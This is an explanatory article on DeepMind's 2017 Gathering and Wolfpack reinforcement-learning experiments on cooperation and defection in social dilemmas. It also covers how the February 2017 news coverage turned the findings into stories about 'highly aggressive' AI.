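# How DeepMind's 2017 Gathering and Wolfpack experiments were reported, and what "aggressive AI" meant

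## What does a reader need to know about learning agents, social dilemmas and AI news in early 2017?

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company in London, built two small computer games, Gathering and Wolfpack, to study how learning programs come to cooperate or obstruct each other. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. In Wolfpack, two players hunt a third. DeepMind made the study public in February 2017, and within days news sites were presenting it as a story about AI that becomes aggressive under pressure.

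Some of the trouble with that story comes from the words "reward", "greed" and "fear". Long before 2017, they had technical meanings that are narrower than their everyday ones.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent becomes more likely to take actions that lead to more reward.

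Someone who has just started a job across town faces a similar problem. In the first week she tries different roads more or less at random and notes how long each trip takes. After a month she has a rule for choosing: she takes the bridge if she leaves before half past seven and the ring road if it is raining. A rule like this, which links what a learner observes to what it does, is called a policy. Finding a good policy is hard partly because a turn into a slow street may save ten minutes further on, so she cannot judge each turn by what happens right after it. She also has to keep trying other roads, because she will never find a better one if she always takes the best road she knows.

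The comparison doesn't extend to the driver's feelings. She hates queues and wants her breakfast, but the agent has only the number, which its programmers attach to certain events (one point for an apple, say). Calling that number a reward doesn't imply that the agent feels pleasure.

Programmers also set a discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the paper covered in the news stories, used a default of 0.99. An apple a hundred steps away therefore counts for about 37% as much as an apple now.

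Their agents were deep Q-networks, or DQNs, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced at DeepMind in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A DQN is a neural network that takes in the screen image and outputs one number for each available action. Each number is an estimate of the total future reward, discounted for delay, if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number. Gathering and Wolfpack each had eight actions, including stepping forward, turning left, standing still and firing the beam.

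At the start of training these estimates are worthless, because the network's internal settings are random. The agent therefore starts by acting entirely at random, and the share of random moves gradually falls to one in ten. The program stores each picture, the action taken, the reward and the next picture. It repeatedly draws samples from this store and adjusts the network slightly, moving the estimate for an action closer to the reward that followed plus the network's own estimate of rewards still to come. Over millions of adjustments, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier actions that made it possible, so an action that earns nothing itself can end up with a high estimate. Firing the beam in Gathering is an example, since a hit scores no points and any benefit has to come from apples collected later.

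The results can look like planning. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) described a DQN that learned the arcade game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The DQN received the pixels, the list of available actions and the score. It learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. Nobody had programmed it to do this. Digging the tunnel led to more points than the alternatives, and its estimates came to reflect that.

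DeepMind used one design for all these games but trained a new network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The agents in Gathering were small networks trained on that game, separate from the system that had mastered Go the year before.

Leibo and colleagues had each agent learn as if the other were part of the environment, which bears on everything written about the agents' "hostility". Neither agent reasons about what its opponent is learning or how it will respond. The opponent appears only as a red square whose movements affect how many apples are left.

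### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and the technical sense of "greed" and "fear"

The other half of the study comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Its most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested a game of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists.

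Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's blog post about the study. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and testifying counts as defecting.

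In the research paper, the same dilemma is scored in points, and more points are better. The first number in each cell is the score for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists have a letter for each of the four outcomes. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, here 3. P is the punishment for mutual defection, 1. T is the temptation, what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, 4. S is the sucker's payoff, what the cooperator gets in that case, 0. (This "reward" is one cell of a table. In reinforcement learning the word covers any number the agent receives.)

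Leibo and colleagues take their definition of a social dilemma from earlier work. It requires all of the first three conditions below and at least one of the last two.

| Condition | In words | With the payoffs above |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Cooperating together pays more than defecting together | 3 > 1 |
| R > S | Cooperating together pays more than being exploited | 3 > 0 |
| 2R > T + S | Cooperating together pays more, on average, than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited | 6 > 4 |
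| T > R, "greed" | Exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it | 4 > 3 |
| P > S, "fear" | Defecting together pays more than being exploited | 1 > 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both give a player reason to defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better by one point in either case, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

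A game can also meet only one of the two conditions. In Chicken, with the paper's payoffs, R is 3, T is 4, S is 1 and P is 0. There is greed, since T exceeds R, but no fear, because a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. Stag Hunt, where R is 4, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, has fear but no greed. Nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but cooperating alone still gives the worst result.

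All of this is a comparison of numbers in a table. If two coin tosses chose the moves, T would still be greater than R, so the game would still have "greed" in it, even though coins can't be greedy. In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a simulation study of cooperation among companies, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) define greed as the gap between T and R and fear as the gap between P and S. They state explicitly that they do not mean "any cognitive or affective process" that the English words may suggest, and mention that the usage had bothered other scholars.

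The labels "greed" and "fear" began as descriptions of how a person might feel in the game, and they describe people quite well. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) uses the clearer terms "structural" greed and fear, and measures each by dividing its payoff gap by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The measure depends only on the game's payoffs, so both come to one quarter in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, whoever or whatever is playing.

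Cooperating is a single move in the table, but in life it is usually a long course of behaviour that someone has to learn to carry out, and it comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies instead of single moves. They ran games between trained agents, averaged the scores to fill in the four cells, and checked the same inequalities. They called a game that satisfied these inequalities a sequential social dilemma.

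A DQN agent also differs from the textbook player of the Prisoner's Dilemma, who sees the payoff table and works out that defection is better. The agent never sees a table, and if it ends up defecting, it does so because defecting tended to precede higher scores during training.

### AI in the news before February 2017

Most people who had heard of DeepMind in early 2017 knew it for its Go program, AlphaGo. In Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Hassabis (2016), the company's chief executive, covered the match game by game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. In his entry for the first game, he wrote that Lee made "very aggressive moves" and that AlphaGo "did not back down from the fights". Readers would have understood these common board-game terms as describing how the game was played rather than anyone's temper.

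Warnings about AI from famous people were also circulating widely. In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" to humanity. Kedmey (2014) reported the remark under the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Two years later, Stephen Hawking gave a speech at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, which the University of Cambridge published as *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Hawking hoped that AI might help to end disease and poverty, but he also said it could one day develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. He cited the victory at Go as a sign of what was coming, so journalists could draw on an existing link between DeepMind's game-playing programs and the fate of humanity.

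In January 2017, weeks before the study, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, gathered researchers and business leaders at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced 23 principles for AI, which the institute presented on 2 February in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). GeekWire linked the conference to the worries of Hawking and Musk. Kirkpatrick (2017) shared Newsweek's headline, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*, with readers of the robotics site Robohub.

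Despite these examples, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one in the New York Times between January 1986 and mid-2016. It is the one newspaper whose AI coverage has been measured over a long period. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers more than three million of its articles from those years. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate each one for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for particular hopes and fears. The share of articles mentioning AI rose steeply from late 2009, and both optimistic and pessimistic coverage grew with it.

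The share of AI articles that raised fears of humans losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz gave their raters Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, as an example of this fear.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control over thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of three raters saw the fear in it. When the researchers checked that rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about one paragraph in five was a false positive. However, a classifier they ran on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend, so the rise is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful. The New York Times is also a poor guide to tabloids and websites that depend on clicks, where much of the DeepMind story would run. The safest reading is that AI coverage was plentiful and mostly favorable, with a small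 but growing number of stories about machines escaping control.

DeepMind released its paper and blog post in early February 2017. They reported that agents in Gathering learned to fire the beam more often when apples were scarce, and that agents in Wolfpack learned to hunt together more when joint captures brought a larger reward. By 14 February, the Greek news site Protothema had published a version of the story, headlined *Google's new AI has learned to become "Highly Aggressive" in stressful situations*. It opened with Hawking and Skynet, then explained what happens "when DeepMind feels like it's about to lose".

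## What did the Gathering and Wolfpack experiments measure and find?

Leibo and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they varied how fast apples grew back in Gathering and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. In the second, they varied the reward for a joint capture in Wolfpack and how close the hunters had to be for a capture to count as joint. In the third, they used both games and varied how much weight the learners gave to later rewards, how much past experience they trained on, and the size of their networks.

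### The rules of Gathering

Gathering takes place on a flat grid with a patch of apples. Collecting an apple earns one point, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice is tagged, which removes it from the grid for a set time.

Tagging earns no points, and the tagged player loses only the time it could have spent collecting apples. Each agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects, so it gets no bonus for finishing ahead of its rival. The image each agent receives shows part of the grid and no score.

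The researchers varied how long apples and tagged players took to return, so Gathering has no standard values for these times, and later studies had to choose their own. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) uses 40 steps for apples and 20 for tagged players. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses 25 steps for both, on a 38-by-16 grid with about 120 places where apples grow.

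Each agent in the 2017 study saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and nothing behind it. Its neural network had two hidden layers of 32 units each and eight outputs. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 34,000 adjustable numbers, which is very few for a neural network.

The policy used only the current image. An agent could react to a rival in front of it, but it had no record of having been hit a moment earlier, so it could not remember an attack and retaliate.

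Each game lasted 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 games. Both agents learned at the same time, each with its own network and its own store of experience. By default, each store held the most recent 100,000 steps, or roughly the last hundred games. Each agent therefore trained on its rival's recent behaviour, which kept changing as the rival learned.

### Counting shots

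To compare policies, the researchers counted how many times an agent fired the beam over a stretch of play and divided by the time both players were on the grid. They called the result the beam-use rate, or "aggressiveness".

The rate counts every beam an agent fires, whether or not it hits. An accurate agent that needs only two beams for each tag could therefore score lower than an inaccurate one that removes its rival less often. Leibo and colleagues fairly describe the rate as a proxy for the tendency to defect.

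Some shots were random, so they are not evidence of anything an agent had learned. At the end of the exploration schedule, agents still chose one move in ten at random, and about one in eight of those was a shot. At that rate, an agent that had learned no use for the beam would still fire it about once every 80 steps.

Dividing by the time both players were present makes sense, because an agent on its own has nobody to tag. However, the definition is unclear about whether shots fired during the rival's absence were counted. If they were, long removals would raise the rate by themselves. An agent that fired 20 stray shots in a 1,000-step game would have a rate of 2% if the rival was there throughout, but 4% for the same behaviour if the rival was away for half the game. Any such effect would matter most when comparing short removals with long ones.

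### What happened when apples were scarce

The researchers trained agents while varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a tag removed a rival. Agents fired their beams more often when apples grew back slowly or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", a term that is easy to misread. A high conflict-cost hurts the tagged player but makes tagging more attractive, because the tagger gets more time alone with the apples.

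They also describe the result in two ways. The main text says that highly aggressive policies come from low abundance *or* high conflict-cost, while the chart caption says they come from environments that *combine* scarcity with the possibility of costly action. If apples are scarce but a tagged player comes straight back, only the main text's description would predict highly aggressive policies. The worked example below suggests that the caption is more accurate.

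The size of the effect is less clear. The researchers present the results as charts, and in the text and captions they don't give beam-use rates, the number of training runs per setting or margins of error. Readers can tell that scarcity raised the rate of beam use, but not whether the rate doubled or how much two runs with the same settings differed.

That last omission is a weakness, because training can turn out differently between runs. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained agents five times in each version of a small hunting game and plotted the spread of results. When a single learner controlled both players, separate runs of the same game ended in very different strategies, even in the version with no randomness in its rules.

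There are still good reasons to believe the direction of the scarcity result. In the chart that Leibo and colleagues chose for DeepMind's blog post, the beam-use rate rises with scarcity for both small and large networks. The reason for the increase is also simple enough to work out by hand.

### When does tagging pay?

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every five steps because it has to walk between them. Lining up the rival and hitting it twice takes 10 steps, during which the agent collects nothing. The second hit removes the rival for 50 steps.

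When apples are scarce, the grid produces 0.1 apples a step, and two agents that leave each other alone get 0.05 each. If one agent removes the other for 50 steps, it gets an extra 0.05 apples a step, or 2.5 apples in total. It loses 0.5 apples during the 10 steps it spends aiming, so its net gain is 2 apples.

If the grid produces 0.5 apples a step, two agents collecting as fast as they can take only 0.4 between them, so some apples are left over. An agent gains nothing by removing its rival, and it loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 apples while aiming.

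| Apples produced per step | Steps the rival is away | Apples gained | Apples lost while aiming | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

In the last row, apples are as scarce as in the first, but the rival returns after 5 steps, so tagging loses apples. When apples are this scarce, tagging produces a net gain only if the removal lasts longer than the 10 steps spent aiming. With 50-step removals, tagging no longer produces a net gain once the grid produces more than one apple every three steps.

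The agents don't do this calculation themselves. Early in training, an agent will occasionally hit its rival twice by luck. If apples are scarce, it then collects its next few apples a little faster than usual, and its estimate of the value of firing at a red square straight ahead rises slightly. If apples are plentiful, the same lucky hits don't help it collect apples any faster, and it could have spent the steps it used for firing on collecting them.

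Most importantly, the sum leaves out the risk of being shot. An agent that spends 10 steps aiming may be tagged first and lose 50 steps of collecting. If the rival is likely to fire, tagging it also protects the agent, which makes shooting more valuable even when the apples alone would not justify it. The sum also leaves out misses and dodging, and it treats apples as a steady flow, although an uncollected apple stays where it is. It assumes that the agent already knows how to aim, but learning to aim is important in the third experiment.

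### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it, called the capture radius, gets a reward. If only one wolf is inside the radius, it gets the lone reward, and if both are inside, each gets the team reward.

The researchers justify the difference in reward on the grounds that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can guard it. The rewards represent this risk, so the agents only have to learn that a capture brings a larger reward when the other wolf is close.

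The measure in Wolfpack is the average number of wolves per capture, which lies between one and two. The charts show two minus this average, so a higher number means more lone hunting, just as a higher beam-use rate means more firing in Gathering. A score of 0 means both wolves were present at every capture, and a score of 1 means only one was.

Another made-up example shows why the bonus should matter. A wolf has reached the prey and can either catch it now or wait 10 steps for its partner. Finding the prey again after a capture takes 40 steps. A wolf that never waits earns one lone reward every 40 steps, and a wolf that always waits earns one team reward every 50. Waiting earns more over time if the team reward is more than 1.25 times the lone reward, assuming the prey doesn't escape.

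The agents learned to catch the prey. As Leibo and colleagues had expected, there were more wolves per capture when the team reward was larger and when the capture radius was wider. The wolves also learned two ways of hunting together that nobody had programmed. In some cases, they first found each other and then went after the prey together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until the other arrived.

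The bonus result is better evidence of learned cooperation than the radius result. With a wide radius, a wolf that happens to be nearby counts as a participant, so the average number of wolves per capture would rise even if neither wolf changed its behavior. A larger team bonus doesn't change how captures are counted, so if more wolves are present when it goes up, their policies must have changed. As with Gathering, the text and captions don't give averages, the number of runs or margins of error.

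### Changing the learners

The third experiment drew on social psychology, which has linked people's cooperation in laboratory dilemmas to trust, mood, concern for future consequences and regard for others. Leibo and colleagues wanted to see how far simple learners could model such ideas. They state that DQN agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to these factors. They also limit their model to whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" and exclude conscious deliberation.

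They varied three properties of the learners, each across a range of apple scarcity in Gathering and of team bonus in Wolfpack.

| Change to the learner | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More firing | More lone captures |
| Larger store of experience | Less firing | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger network | More firing | Fewer lone captures |

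The discount factor sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. Tagging reduces an agent's reward at first and increases it later, so it should be less worthwhile for an agent that discounts steeply. In the scarce case of the worked example, with the default factor of 0.99, the extra apples are worth about 1.8 when the agent starts to aim, and the agent gives up about 0.5 by aiming. With a factor of 0.9, the extra apples are worth only 0.17 and the agent gives up 0.33, so tagging is no longer worthwhile.

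When apples were very plentiful, even the agents with high discount factors did not learn to tag. Apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by having the patch to itself.

In Wolfpack, as in Gathering, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily. This is more puzzling than the Gathering result because waiting for a partner also means giving up a reward now for a larger one later, so these agents might be expected to cooperate more. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation.

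The researchers compared the default store of experience, 100,000 steps, with one of a million. The larger store gave each agent more examples of how the other behaved. The researchers suggest that this helped agents in Gathering to avoid being tagged more than it helped them to aim, and that it gave the wolves in Wolfpack more chances to learn to coordinate. Both explanations are plausible, but they report no separate measure of dodging or aiming that would test the first.

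### Why larger networks tagged more and also cooperated more

Leibo and colleagues compared agents with two sizes of neural network and call the effect of size "possibly the most interesting" of these results. Agents with larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues note that the number of hidden units in a network may be read as an agent's "cognitive capacity".

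Their explanation is that behaviour that depends on the other player is harder to learn. To collect apples, an agent needs to know where the apples are and how to reach them, and can mostly ignore its rival. To tag the rival, it has to find a moving target, turn to face it, fire its beam, and hit it again before it gets away. The right action changes with every step the rival takes. A small network may learn to collect apples well but never learn to aim well enough to benefit from using the beam.

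In Wolfpack, a wolf hunting alone only has to follow the prey, but a wolf that cooperates also has to take account of its partner, for instance by holding back when it is next to the prey and its partner is still far away. Larger networks can represent more combinations of prey and partner positions, so they can learn a policy that earns the team reward.

In both games, extra capacity lets an agent learn more complicated behaviour, which it does if that behaviour earns more reward. The more complicated behaviour is tagging in Gathering when apples are scarce, and hunting together in Wolfpack when the team bonus is high. Extra capacity therefore doesn't by itself favour either attack or cooperation.

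The explanation fits the results well, but the researchers did not test it directly. One test would be to make aiming easier, say by widening the beam so that a rough shot still hits. If difficulty aiming holds small networks back, the gap between small and large networks in Gathering should then shrink. One complication, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the most efficient peaceful policies in Gathering may need some coordination too, so that both players don't head for the same apple.

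### How trained policies became a payoff table

Before building a payoff table, Leibo and colleagues had to classify policies as cooperating or defecting. Their formal definition sets two thresholds on a measure such as how often an agent uses its beam. A policy below the lower threshold cooperates, one above the upper threshold defects, and one in between does neither.

In practice, the researchers classified policies as cooperative or defecting by the conditions in which the agents had trained. In Gathering, the cooperators had trained with plentiful apples and short removals and had learned to fire little, while the defectors had trained with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, the cooperators came from games with a wide radius and a large bonus, and the defectors from games with a narrow radius and a small bonus.

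To fill the table's four cells, the researchers drew a cooperator and a defector for each side and ran one game for each of the four possible pairings. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, and built a separate table for each combination of settings.

The apple example shows roughly what such a table looks like. These figures are again illustrative and cover 60 steps of the scarce game with 50-step removals. Two peaceful agents collect 3 apples each. An agent that tags a peaceful rival spends 10 steps aiming, then collects 5 apples in 50 steps alone, while the rival gets 0.5 before it is removed. If both try to tag and succeed equally often, each collects 5 apples half the time and none the other half, an average of 2.5.

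| | Rival only collects | Rival also tags |
|---|---|---|
| **Only collect** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 5 |
| **Also tag** | 5, 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed (5 is more than 3) and fear (2.5 is more than 0.5) in the technical sense. Leibo and colleagues explain their Gathering results the same way. Two defectors tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a cooperator facing a defector never gets.

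In Gathering, some settings produced no social dilemma, and most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Wolfpack's payoff tables matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

Wang and colleagues, a group outside DeepMind, built their own version of Gathering and used a different learning method. They made agents cooperate by adding a share of the rival's apples to an agent's reward, whereas DeepMind's researchers had changed the supply of apples. When these agents played each other, the payoffs again met the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the dilemma doesn't seem to depend on DeepMind's code, on DQNs or on how its researchers picked their defectors.

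A payoff table still doesn't show how hard each policy was to learn. Yasir and colleagues give an example, using the same method on a small grid game in which two agents could hunt a stag together for 25 points each or pick plants for 2. An agent that met the stag alone lost a point. In one version, where the stag moved at random, two cooperative policies averaged about 15.3 points each over 5,000 games, and two defecting policies averaged about 2. A cooperator paired with a defector got less than half a point.

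According to the table, hunting together was by far the better outcome, but agents trained from scratch in that version almost always ended up picking plants. They learned to hunt together only after the researchers had first trained them in a version where plants were worth nothing.

### The aim of the study

This gap between what a policy earns and how hard it is to learn was the main subject of the 2017 paper. Leibo and colleagues took what they call a descriptive view, asking what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule, not how to design agents that play well. They hoped that such models could help with questions like how a community uses a renewable resource, where sustainable behaviour may be harder to learn than overuse. In the blog post, they also mention the economy, traffic and the environment as systems the approach might help people understand.

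The DeepMind researchers were arguing against others who model cooperation using payoff tables alone. They pointed out that a more realistic model is not automatically better, and that there would be little reason to use theirs if it led to the same conclusions as the tables. They therefore needed a case where the conclusions differed.

Larger networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. A researcher who had only the payoff tables would not have expected this difference, because both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which suggests that the same things would encourage cooperation in each. The match is loose, since Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt, and the researchers do not say which of the network-size comparisons used settings where both games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. But the larger networks fired more in Gathering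 however scarce the apples were, so the contrast probably doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of settings.

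## How did the story travel from a research blog to the tabloids?

At least five news organisations covered the study on 9 February 2017, and all five described both Gathering and Wolfpack. Four of them also reported that larger networks had opposite effects in the two games. On 13 February, the Daily Express left out Wolfpack and presented the study as a warning from Google about an AI that turns on its rivals when "stressed".

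### From 9 to 14 February

DeepMind probably released the blog post by Leibo and colleagues on 9 February 2017, although its website now dates the post to the 2nd. The first news reports appeared on the 9th, and the reporters thought the post was new. The Verge, in *Google's DeepMind pits AI against AI* (2017), described the study as "published today". Bloomberg reported on the 9th that DeepMind had put the paper online on "Thursday", which most likely meant that day, although the 2nd was also a Thursday. In *News distortion example* (2017), a post on a personal blog on Monday the 13th, Jed Hartman placed DeepMind's post "last week". An older copy of DeepMind's post carries no date. The 2nd may be the day someone drafted the post, or a date the company added later.

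Matt Burgess covered the study for WIRED UK, and more of the later stories use his wording than anyone else's. A Blogspot blog reposted his article in full under the title *Google Deep Mind AI adapts to the environment it is in* (Burgess, 2017), and the quotations here follow that copy. WIRED's own headline described DeepMind's AI as becoming "'highly aggressive' when it feels like it's going to lose". The phrase "highly aggressive" comes from the research paper, where it describes learned policies. The idea that the AI feels something seems to have come from WIRED, since neither "feel" nor "lose" appears in DeepMind's blog post.

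WIRED also had a milder title for the same article, *DeepMind's AI can learn to act aggressively* (WIRED UK, 2017), which appears in a reader's bookmark from 16 February. WIRED may have used both titles from the start, since websites often give search engines a different title from the one shown above the text, or an editor may have toned the headline down during the week.

Bloomberg's story opened with the question of whether our future "robot overlords" would decide to kill us or cooperate with us. Other outlets reran it the same day, including IoT World Today, as *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017), and the South African site TechCentral, as *Will robots kill us? Google finds out…*. The article under these headlines was among the more careful ones of the week. It gave the researchers' explanation for the effect of network size and reported an e-mail in which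 Leibo explained that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intent.

The other reports of 9 February relied on DeepMind's blog post. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* and The Verge explained that aiming is difficult. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) quoted the blog post at length. After a joke that the Gathering result might sound like bad news for humanity, it immediately turned to Wolfpack.

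WIRED and Bloomberg appear to be the only outlets that got comments from Leibo. Later articles that quoted him took his words from one or the other, usually with credit. The many stories of the following weeks were therefore based on only a paper, a blog post, some remarks to WIRED and an e-mail to Bloomberg.

Gizmodo followed with *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful*. The article shows no date, but its writer, Rhett Jones, credited Bloomberg, and ScienceAlert credited Jones, so it appeared between 9 and 14 February. Jones opened with a joke about AI finishing us off if climate change, nuclear weapons or Donald Trump didn't do it first. He repeated Leibo's hope, reported by Bloomberg, that future agents might "reason about other agent's beliefs and goals", but left out the explanation just before it that the current agents had no memory and could not do this.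 That explanation would have weakened any story about agents that sense defeat coming, and the ScienceAlert, HuffPost UK and Express articles that followed also omitted it.

Morris (2017) covered the study for Fortune on the 12th in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*. The headline was among the mildest of the week, but Morris drew one of the broadest conclusions. He reasoned that if smart robots have no "inherent hesitation" to harm each other, they would presumably also harm a human who got in their way.

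Then the story moved to general-interest outlets. The identifier in the web address of HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* suggests that the page dates from 09:47 on Monday 13 February. The Daily Express published its version at 10:47. The blog that reposted WIRED's article also reposted the Express article (Martin, 2017), as *Google's DeepMind becomes 'highly aggressive' when stressed warns search giant*. The repost is probably faithful, because it matches several phrases that Hartman quoted from the Express that same day.

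ScienceAlert, a popular science site, published its version at about the same time. Protothema posted the earliest dated copy at 12:35 on 14 February, with only a link marked "Source" at the end. We know the text is ScienceAlert's because on 22 February the briefing site OODA Loop credited ScienceAlert for an excerpt that matches Protothema's copy word for word, and ScienceAlert's own later version repeats most of it.

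Several other outlets ran the story, in copies that show no exact date. IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI* drew on the research paper and WIRED. Martindale's *How do you teach AI to play nice?*, for Digital Trends, credited The Verge. TechRadar's *Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans* was based on the blog post. *Google tests AI's natural killer instincts* (2017), on the technology blog Fanatical Futurist, combined Gizmodo's opening with The Verge's account of the experiments, in places almost word for word.

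### Sixteen headlines

The table below is a convenience sample of English-language news reports from around February 2017 that are still easy to find, either on the original site or as reposts. It leaves out opinion columns and articles whose full text or headline is missing. A headline counts as attributing a feeling or motive if it gives the AI a feeling, wish, instinct or character trait. "Aggressive" alone doesn't count, because it can describe just behaviour.

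| Outlet | Date | Headline | Feeling or motive in headline? | Wolfpack in article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED UK, Burgess | 9 Feb | DeepMind's AI … 'highly aggressive' when it feels like it's going to lose | Yes ("feels") | Yes |
| Bloomberg, in IoT World Today | 9 Feb | Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate | No | Yes |
| Bloomberg, in TechCentral | 9 Feb | Will robots kill us? Google finds out… | No | Yes |
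| The Verge | 9 Feb | Google's DeepMind pits AI against AI to see if they fight or cooperate | No | Yes |
| Engadget | 9 Feb | DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation | No | Yes |
| SiliconANGLE | 9 Feb | DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate – just like people | No | Yes |
| Gizmodo | 9–14 Feb | Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful | Yes ("instinct") | Yes |
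| Fortune, Morris | 12 Feb | Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate | No | Described but not named |
| HuffPost UK | 13 Feb | Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants | Yes ("wants") | Yes |
| Daily Express, Martin | 13 Feb | AI WARNING: Google's DeepMind becomes 'highly aggressive' when stressed warns search giant | Yes ("stressed") | No |
| ScienceAlert, in Protothema | 14 Feb | Google's new AI has learned to become "Highly Aggressive" in stressful situations | Yes ("stressful") | Yes |
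| Fanatical Futurist | Feb | Google tests AI's natural killer instincts, discovers society must be very, very careful | Yes ("instincts") | Yes |
| IBTimes UK | Undated | Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive' or cooperate | No | Yes |
| TechRadar | Undated | Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans | Yes ("selfish") | Yes |
| Digital Trends, Martindale | Undated | How do you teach AI to play nice? … | No | Yes |
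| Nature World News (2017) | 13 Feb | (headline known only from the web address) | Not counted | Yes |

The table includes the last row, as an exception to the rule about missing headlines, because Nature World News returned to the study a month later. The headline counts below cover the other fifteen rows.

Seven of the fifteen headlines give the AI a feeling or motive. One of six did on 9 February, compared with three of four from the 12th to the 14th. The sample is too small and haphazard to estimate how the press as a whole behaved, but the increase fits the order of events, in which technology sites reported first and outlets with a broader readership followed.

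Only the Express left out Wolfpack, the hunting game, though Fortune described it without naming it. Headlines omitted it far more often than articles did. None of the seven headlines that include a feeling or motive mentions cooperation, whereas seven of the other eight do, if "play nice" counts. Readers who saw only the HuffPost UK or ScienceAlert headline would not have known that half the study was about agents learning to hunt together, although both articles explained it.

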